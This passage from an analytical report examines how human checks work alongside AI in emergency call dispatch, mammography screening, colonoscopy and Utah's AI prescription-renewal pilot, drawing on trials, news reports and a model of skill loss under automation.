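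The caller's description is a likely common cause of failure, since both the dispatcher and the software depend on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) cites a later study of the Copenhagen system's errors, which found that the cardiac arrests the system missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or a language barrier. A video link from the caller's phone might be a more independent safeguard, because the dispatcher could see the patient's chest.

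Recognising a cardiac arrest is also only part of the dispatcher's task. Even with alerts, dispatchers started CPR instructions in only 206 of the 296 arrests they recognised. Only 17 callers in the alert group could not reach the patient. A centre that wants more patients to get CPR might gain more by finding out why dispatchers did not start instructions in the other calls than by improving the software.

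### The trial in Sweden

Lee and colleagues found only two randomised trials of AI in emergency dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. The second, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result. Dispatchers in two Swedish regions often have to choose which of two or more waiting patients with less urgent problems should get the one ambulance that becomes free. In the trial, the dispatcher selected these patients on screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient at highest risk, in red if its confidence was high and orange if it was lower. The dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls.

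Across 1,245 such situations, the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs 68.3 percent of the time with the software's help and 62.5 percent without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). That is one more correct choice in every 17. The evidence is fragile because the interval only just excludes no effect and the researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases, for reasons connected with a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. The trial did not measure whether patients recovered better.

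The different results may have to do with timing. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they were about to choose, and following it took no extra resources, because the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. The Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation, and dispatchers who followed it had to overrule their own impression of the call. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two trials also differed in their patients and software.

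### Seattle's prompts

The Seattle Fire Department uses live AI prompts to help decide which medical callers to transfer to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance immediately. The software, from the Danish company Corti, which also makes the cardiac arrest software, has analysed all medical calls to 911, the US emergency number, since December 2023. The department did not tell callers or hold a public review. It confirmed the practice in May 2026, two months after the Seattle Times began asking, as Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*.

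A false alarm in Copenhagen sends an ambulance to someone who may not need it, whereas a wrong prompt in Seattle can delay a needed ambulance by leading a dispatcher to transfer the patient to a nurse. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation or a ride to a clinic, or order an ambulance. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that in 2022 the city exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its time standards and stopped tracking them. That year Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours after a transfer, despite calling 911 again several times. She was later found dead in her apartment, and the ambulance company settled a lawsuit by her estate in 2026. The AI prompts did not exist when she called, but the same exemption applies to patients whom dispatchers transfer after a prompt.

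Fire officials stress that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Dispatchers therefore have the authority to check the software, and they hear the same call that the software processes, but they lack feedback. If nobody records how long transferred patients wait, neither dispatchers nor the department can learn which transfers were mistakes.

The prompts seem to affect what dispatchers do. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32 percent, though Corti had announced a 50 percent increase. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, credited the technology with the increase. He had also hoped that dispatchers would start to use the nurse line at similar rates, but they did not. Corti's spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols. Without outcomes for the extra patients, nobody can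 say whether they needed an ambulance.

Overall accuracy does not distinguish between rating patients as too urgent and rating them as not urgent enough. The second error matters most for a service that diverts patients. Lee and colleagues describe a model by Wang and colleagues that classified 60.8 percent of calls correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for call-centre specialists. The model rated fewer patients as too urgent than the specialists did, but it rated more as not urgent enough, 8.1 percent compared with 6.7 percent.

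### The warning about accents, disability and race

A technology officer in Seattle's government had raised a related concern in 2019, when the department was starting to experiment with AI. She warned in a memo that AI could treat callers unequally in life-or-death decisions, and recommended countermeasures, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, a reprint of a November 2026 Seattle Times article, says her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". The memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), which adds that experts want the department to suspend the system until it has been publicly evaluated.

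Nobody has published evidence that Seattle's prompts are biased, but there are good reasons to check. Hildt reports that the Copenhagen software had difficulty with accents, dialects and callers who did not speak Danish. Lee and colleagues review another study in which the best of three speech recognition models had a word error rate of 42 percent. Seattle's fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told the city council that the prompts depend on a caller's words, pace and tone, all of which a disability can affect. Dispatchers may also struggle to understand some of these callers, so they may be least able to catch the software's errors with the callers for whom it is least reliable.

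In September 2026, officials told the council that the University of Washington was evaluating the prompts. The Copenhagen design would suit this evaluation. The department could hide a random half of the prompts, compare how many patients in each group later needed urgent care, and report results separately for callers with accents or speech impairments. It would need to track the ambulances that nurses order, which Bob Kettle, the council's public safety chairman, also wants.

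The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a trial of a different Corti product, which transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. Paramedics tell patients about the software, and patients can refuse it. People who call 911 are not told about the prompts and cannot refuse them, although the prompts can affect whether an ambulance comes. Sayre has said the next step is to use the prompts for more serious calls as well.

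### When AI answers first

Some American call centres also let AI answer calls. Beekman reports that the 911 agencies of Snohomish and Kitsap counties in Washington state recently put AI agents on their non-emergency lines. According to compliancehub.wiki, New Orleans officials confirmed in August 2026 that an AI voice agent had answered one category of 911 calls since 2023 without callers being told. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* on a poll of 740 emergency communications staff, in which 42 percent of centres were using, testing or considering AI. Respondents wanted to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that AI would never replace human staff.

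Starting with non-emergency calls limits the harm from most errors, but it relies on callers to choose the right number. Someone with mild chest discomfort may call the non-emergency line because they do not want to make a fuss. A human call-taker might hear that the caller is short of breath. If an AI agent answers, a person can notice this only if the agent detects that the call needs a person and transfers it, or if the caller asks for one. In Copenhagen and Seattle, by contrast, the dispatcher hears the whole call, whatever the software does.

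There is little published evidence on how well AI agents handle emergency calls. Lee and colleagues found one study in which a system based on large language models gave appropriate advice in 91 percent of simulated emergency calls. Before opening a line answered by an AI agent, a centre could have actors call it with disguised emergencies, in a range of accents and with background noise, and measure how many reach a person and how quickly. It could also let callers reach a person at any time by saying a single word, though this would not help someone who doesn't realise the problem is serious.

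## AI in mammography and colonoscopy

Breast cancer screening provides the strongest evidence that automation does not always weaken human checks. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because one may catch a cancer that the other misses. In a large Swedish trial, software sent most mammograms to only one radiologist. The radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers. In colonoscopy, however, after doctors in Poland began using AI, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before.

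### The MASAI trial

The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), took place within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists switched on the marks only after reading the scan without them. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests.

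Dropping so many second readings risked missing cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. They therefore checked the results after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000, so they continued the trial.

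Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the screening results for all the women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, add the interval cancers, which are those not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
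|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rate was 29 percent higher in the AI group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 9 to 51 percent. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small ones. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue.

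The result for interval cancers is less certain. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. It narrowly met that standard, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have come to light later, and finding them early may help those women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three main analyses measured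 this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### How fewer readings could find more cancers

Lång and colleagues show where the radiologists found the cancers among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
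| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

A second reader can help far more in a group where one woman in 14 has cancer than in one where one in 5,000 does. As in the earlier worked example, the gain depends on identifying the risky cases in advance, which the software seems to have done well. The table alone does not prove this, because a radiologist reading the low-risk scans alone could have missed cancers. But if that had happened often, there should have been more interval cancers.

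The change concentrated the radiologists' work on the riskiest scans. In the full trial, scans with a score of 10 accounted for about 13 percent of the initial readings in the AI group. The share would have been about 7 percent if two people had read every scan. But no woman in the AI group had more initial readers than the women in the control group. Redistributing the readings can therefore explain why detection did not fall, but it cannot explain the increase.

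The rise probably came from the scores and marks. Lång and colleagues expected that knowing a scan's score would lead radiologists to look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms about the others, and that the marks would help them notice things they had overlooked. The trial tested these features together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

A German study gives some idea of how such software changes a radiologist's attention. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared 260,739 women whose scans were read by at least one radiologist using AI support and 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it. The program tagged more than half the scans as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged scan and 67 seconds on any other. After adjustment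 for differences between the groups, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

The program also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only when a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious but the software had classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, and accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. Useful alerts were much rarer in the Copenhagen trial of emergency calls. The German alert came after the radiologist's decision, so it never interrupted someone who had already seen the problem. The other radiologist reading the scan might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alert.

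Eisemann and colleagues' figures also contain a possible sign of automation bias. Among scans that the software classified as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group, where they did not see the classification. Seeing a scan labelled "normal" could have made radiologists look less closely. But these rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the difference may have another explanation. The extra cancers that the AI group found among the other scans far outnumbered any cancers missed this way.

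Radiologists in MASAI were told to recall every woman whose scan the software ranked in the highest 1 percent of risk, unless it was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 percent of this group. Overruling the software kept false positives low. Judging whether they did so too readily would require knowing how many of the women they did not recall later developed cancer.

### Replacing one of two readers

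Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested a more direct substitution. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and a program called Insight MMG read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. None of the three had access to the others' results. If any of them flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it, with the AI's findings in front of them, and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers had flagged:

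| Readers | Cancers found | Difference from two radiologists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 4% more (0 to 9% more) |
| AI alone | 246 | 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 8% more (4 to 11% more) |

According to Diagnostic Imaging (2023), replacing one radiologist with AI would save 100,000 readings in a population of 100,000 women and add 1,562 consensus discussions. One radiologist and the AI flagged more scans than two radiologists did, but after the discussions they recalled 4 percent fewer women. In the "AI alone" result, the software made the initial selection by itself, but two people still examined every scan it flagged in a consensus discussion, so this is not evidence for screening without radiologists.

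The trial's design limits what it shows about the human check, because two radiologists read every scan and so neither worked knowing that a machine was the only other reader. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that the AI fully replaced one radiologist in 2023, after the trial, and that detection rose while recalls fell. This suggests that the benefit continued after the change, though a comparison over time is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

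### What the screening trials leave open

These results are already influencing practice. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian guideline panel now suggests using AI to choose between single and double reading. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, some clinics in the United States and Hungary use AI, as does the programme in Denmark's capital region.

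MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, but a programme that adopts its method today may get a different version. An update could change which scans score 10 and therefore which women get a second reader. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them. These tests would show whether a version gives low scores to known cancers, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores and marks.

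Results may also differ between programmes. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 14 studies of AI reading alone and found that accuracy varied too much for a new programme to expect the average. They recommend testing the software locally before use. MASAI used one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

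The software and the radiologists may also miss the same cancers. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI had missed. If their misses were independent, these figures would imply that all three missed only about two cancers. Yet about 82 interval cancers appeared in MASAI's AI group, which was of similar size. Some of those will have grown after the screening. Others may have been invisible to both people and software, because dense breast tissue can hide a tumour. The poor image is then a common cause of both misses, so adding a second reader, whether human or software, helps little.

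Lobular cancers might be another example. Radiologists in MASAI found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without, although they found more invasive cancers overall with AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that did not find lower AI scores for lobular cancers. Even so, a programme that tracked only total detection would not notice if AI helped radiologists find more common cancers but led them to miss more of a rarer type.

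MASAI screened women for only 20 months, too short to show the effects of years of changed practice. The radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they spent about half their sessions reading without AI. This made the comparison fairer, but it gave them regular practice at reading unaided, which they would lose if a programme used AI for every scan. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too heavily on AI over time.

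### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which such software raised the detection rate, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in the other.

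In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. They used records from September 2021 to March 2022 at four Polish centres, which introduced AI in late 2021 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*), and compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

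The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that each of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that most of the doctors had a lower rate afterwards, in several centres.

This was not a randomised comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. Adenomas are much more common in older patients and in men, so a shift towards younger patients or women would lower the detection rate. After adjustment for age and sex, however, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower once AI had been introduced, compared with about 27 percent lower before adjustment. The adjustment cannot rule out other differences between patients, busier clinics in the later months,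 or an unusually high detection rate before AI was introduced.

The cause may also have been a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may search less actively when it is off. Skill built up over 2,000 examinations seems unlikely to disappear within a few months, but habits can change that fast, and the researchers spoke of "a genuine change in behavior". The distinction affects the remedy, since a reminder might restore a habit but a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Measuring the same doctors again after several weeks without AI would help to tell the two apart.

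Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Scimex. The finding needs confirmation from other hospitals. Sánchez's review relies on this study alone for the claim that unaided detection declines in colonoscopy. He last searched the literature in August 2026 and selected studies for relevance without trying to include them all, so others may exist. He classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

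If AI does weaken doctors' unaided performance, it could also bias the trials that show its benefits. When the same doctors examine some patients with AI and others without, exposure to AI could lower their results in the comparison group and make the software look more helpful than it is. MASAI shows little sign of this. The same radiologists read for both groups, and the control group's detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000 was about the same as the programme's rate before the trial. However, those radiologists still worked without AI in about half their sessions, which may have helped preserve their unaided performance.

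### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Bainbridge argued that operators lose skill when they stop doing the work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add an economic reason why an organisation might knowingly let this happen. In their model, people and an automated checker both look for errors. People's skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training, and the checker sometimes stops working.

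The model measures how well the people and the checker together can tell errors from correct work, using a number called *d′*. Its square is a sum:

*d′*² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline is what people can do without special training, and the checker contributes nothing when it fails. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of correct work, the share of errors it detects is Φ(*d′* − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

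In Gan and Gan's illustration, the baseline contributes 0.25 to *d′*² and the best checker contributes 16. An organisation that has relied on this checker for a long time keeps a skill level of only 0.48. While the checker works, *d′*² is 16.73, so *d′* is 4.09 and the organisation detects 99.3 percent of errors. When the checker first fails, *d′*² drops to 0.73 and the organisation detects only 21.5 percent.

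The organisation lets skill fall so low because skill adds little while the checker works. By the formula, one more unit of skill would raise detection by only 0.2 percentage points with the best checker running. With the weakest checker, which contributes 2.25, the same unit would add about 10 points. Practice costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the better checker buys less of it:

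| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These percentages come from a model with invented costs and failure rates, not from measurements in any workplace. The modelled organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every error, so carelessness does not explain its weak reserve. Averaged over periods when the checker works and periods when it has failed, the organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 percent with the weakest. The better checker is still the better choice on average, so an organisation that looks only at average results may not protect the reserve.

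Gan and Gan suggest setting a minimum detection rate that people must reach whenever the checker fails. A 50 percent minimum would add about 15 percent to the organisation's costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two. The organisation could also accept more false alarms during a failure. Raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent would increase detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, but people would have to handle four times as many false alarms.

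Retraining after a failure comes too late for cases that arrive before it takes effect. Suppose people lose 10 percent of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To still have one unit of skill in the last period before the training helps, they must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.37 units.

The model assumes that a good checker makes human skill less useful, but Gan and Gan acknowledge that some tools make expert judgement more valuable. The model also concerns failures that people notice. If the software gets worse unnoticed, nobody knows that the reserve of human skill is needed, so Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing people and also testing the checker on new cases. They regard the Polish study as the closest medical observation to their model, but not as proof of its mechanism.

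In mammography, falling back on human readers requires enough staff as well as skill. In MASAI, Transpara failed to score only 0.7 percent of scans, and two radiologists read each of these in the usual way. If the software failed across a whole programme, returning to double reading would require 79 percent more readings, too many for a programme that had cut its staff to match the new workload. The programme could let the scans wait for a few days, which is safer in screening than in most of the services examined so far. If the software fails during a colonoscopy, the doctor has to rely on unaided skill immediately or repeat the examination later.

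### Rules that require recent practice

Some regulators already require people to keep practising. As Gan and Gan summarise the American rules, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

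The reactor rules are more demanding because they combine routine work with practice for rare emergencies and a test of the result. The pilots' rule requires recent take-offs and landings, but a pilot could meet it with little hand flying in between. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. Other research found that pilots who rely on automation retain the physical skill of controlling the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flight requires.

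Encouraging practice gives little assurance that it happens unless it is recorded. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to include manual flying in their operations and training. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

A hospital could adopt similar rules for colonoscopy by requiring each doctor to do some examinations without AI to stay in practice. However, if the software does find more adenomas, patients examined without it would be more likely to have one missed. Checking that the practice worked would also be slow. The hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. It could pool results across doctors, or test doctors on recorded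 examinations, though a recording does not test how well a doctor moves the camera.

Breast screening programmes can test radiologists' unaided reading more easily because they store mammograms and later learn which women had cancer. Several times a year, they could have radiologists read sets of old scans without the AI's scores or marks, and count both missed cancers and false alarms. Gan and Gan's calculations show that these sets must be large, because even 100 scans with cancer and 100 without would reveal a radiologist far below the required standard, but not a small decline since the previous test.

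## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah

Utah is testing a service that could eventually renew most of its patients' prescriptions before any doctor looks at them, whereas in the breast screening trials at least one radiologist read every scan. The company Doctronic's chatbot asks patients questions and decides whether to renew the medicine. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and Deseret News (2026) reported that it had gone live in December.

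A renewal authorises a further supply when a prescription has no refills left. The Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello explains that pharmacists generally cannot authorise renewals, and that doctors who do so by email are not paid for the work. Utah's contract with Doctronic suspends enforcement of the licensing rules that would otherwise stop software from authorising renewals. The contract is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), although the parties signed it in October 2025.

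### What the system covers and checks

The contract lists about 190 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

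The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid. But the same memo lists thyroid tests, and kidney tests for patients on metformin, as examples of useful information that a full medical record may contain and a pharmacy record does not.

Patients confirm that they are in Utah, upload identification and a selfie, and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). They also photograph the label or bottle. The software matches the name to the patient and searches Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. Patients then answer questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests they should have had.

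If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal, which is marked as coming from an AI when it reaches the pharmacist. The software must hand the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex, the patient may have a complication, or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

### How the doctors' review shrinks

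Under the contract, the doctors' review comes after the renewal in phase two and covers only a sample in phase three, though doctors continue to handle the cases that the AI passes to them:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

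The contract sets the review requirement by number of patients, but Medical Economics (2026) and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both describe a stricter rule, in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The contract lists drugs in about nine classes, so that rule would require about 2,250 reviews before the AI could work alone in all of them.

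In April 2026, the state promised in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that phase two would not begin until phase one had shown consistent safety. The contract lists the measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for them.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one after about seven months. In July, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the reduction in oversight as a plan. The contract's first 12 months ran until that month, and the contract allows one extension of up to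 a year.

The state has meanwhile approved pilots by other companies, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Nolla's pilot extends to first prescriptions for acne, according to Yesil.

### A HAZOP of one renewal

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s to examine plants pipe by pipe. A team takes one step of a process and writes down what it should achieve, called its intention. The team then applies a set of guide words to the intention to identify possible deviations. For a pipe that should carry 10 litres a minute, "no" leads the team to consider a blockage, and "more" leads it to consider a valve stuck open. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, possible losses and existing safeguards, and recommends changes where the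 safeguards are weak.

The intention of "renew this prescription" could be that the right patient gets the same drug and dose before the supply runs out, after a check that the drug is still suitable. The table applies five guide words to this intention, with causes and safeguards drawn mainly from the contract and the memo. The last column shows which safeguards disappear once doctors no longer review renewals in advance.

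| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Loss | Safeguards that remain | Safeguard that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The patient gets no renewal | The software cannot read the label | Untreated illness | Emergency supply from a pharmacist | None |
| More | The AI renews a short steroid course as if it were long-term treatment | The pharmacy record does not show when treatment should end | High blood sugar, weakened bones | Limits on days and number of renewals; pharmacist | A doctor who sees that the course should be over |
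| Late | The renewal arrives after the tablets run out | The request waits for a doctor | A blood clot after missed doses of a blood thinner | Emergency supply from a pharmacist | None |
| Other than | The AI renews a drug that the patient's own doctor has stopped | The old prescription still looks active | The harm that made the doctor stop it | Questions to the patient; Surescripts; pharmacist | A doctor who notices that the answers do not fit the drug |
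| Part of | The AI extends the supply without a proper check of the patient | No recent blood test or blood pressure reading | Bleeding or kidney damage that nobody detects in time | Questions to the patient; pharmacist | A doctor who asks for test results |

Doctors' review does little to prevent the "no" and "late" deviations. If the software cannot identify the patient or read the label, it displays a message that it cannot help and an email address for technical support, so a doctor may never see the request. Waiting for a doctor's review also causes late renewals, so removing the review should make them rarer. Utah also lets pharmacists supply a patient's regular medicine in an emergency without a prescriber's approval, usually for 30 days.

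"More" also covers a double supply. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber to a renewal, so the prescriber could issue another. Doctronic sends its renewals to Surescripts, but the prescriber would have to check there to find them.

The Surescripts check protects against some forms of the "other than" deviation better than others. If a doctor has changed the dose, the database should contain a newer prescription, and the software must hand the case over. But the database may contain nothing new if the doctor only told the patient to stop. A doctor reviewing the case would lack the same information unless they telephoned the patient or obtained the full record.

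The hazards a team finds using the guide word "part of" depend on how it has defined the renewal step. If the step is meant only to send the same prescription to the pharmacy, the guide word suggests little more than a missing line on a form, but if the step includes reassessing the patient, it suggests a missed examination. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, takes the broader view that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. Much of the dispute about the pilot is therefore about the purpose of a renewal.

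The AI's questions cannot replace every part of an examination. An article in Drug Topics (2026) points out that the software cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who takes lisinopril to lower it, but a pharmacist can. Doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other preventive care, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article by Mello.

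### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. They judged 69 percent of its handovers appropriate and the rest too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

| AI's decision | Requests | Reviewer agreed | Reviewer did not agree |
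|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Hand over to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 thought it too cautious |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If the pilot was still in phase one and the state kept to the contract's count, it had covered at most 250 patients, though officials could have extended the phase. If each of 250 patients made one request, there would be 180 recommendations to renew, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the doctors' agreement would be about 86 to 94 percent.

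The state also reports a 97 percent agreement rate, which includes cases where a second doctor approved a renewal after the first had asked for more information. Seeking a second opinion only on disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer comparison would also have the second doctor review some renewals that the first had approved. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, describe doctors as agreeing with the AI as often as with each other.

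A greater weakness is that the reviewers judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, as TechTarget reports. If a patient on a blood thinner does not mention a recent stomach ulcer, the AI may approve the renewal and the doctor who reads the answers may agree. The omission is then a common cause of both errors, just as the wrong margin in the radiotherapy experiment distorted both the plan and the check on it. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in May its chair, Alan Smith, raised the problem of patients leaving out their history.

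The doctors' requests for more information, such as laboratory results, are among the most useful findings because they show where a doctor wanted evidence from outside the conversation. In about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals, neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information available. At the phase three sampling rate, about 20 of those 22 would be issued without any doctor reviewing them.

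The disagreements do not seem to have been dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page updated about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and says that Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. But the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

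### What 250 cases can show

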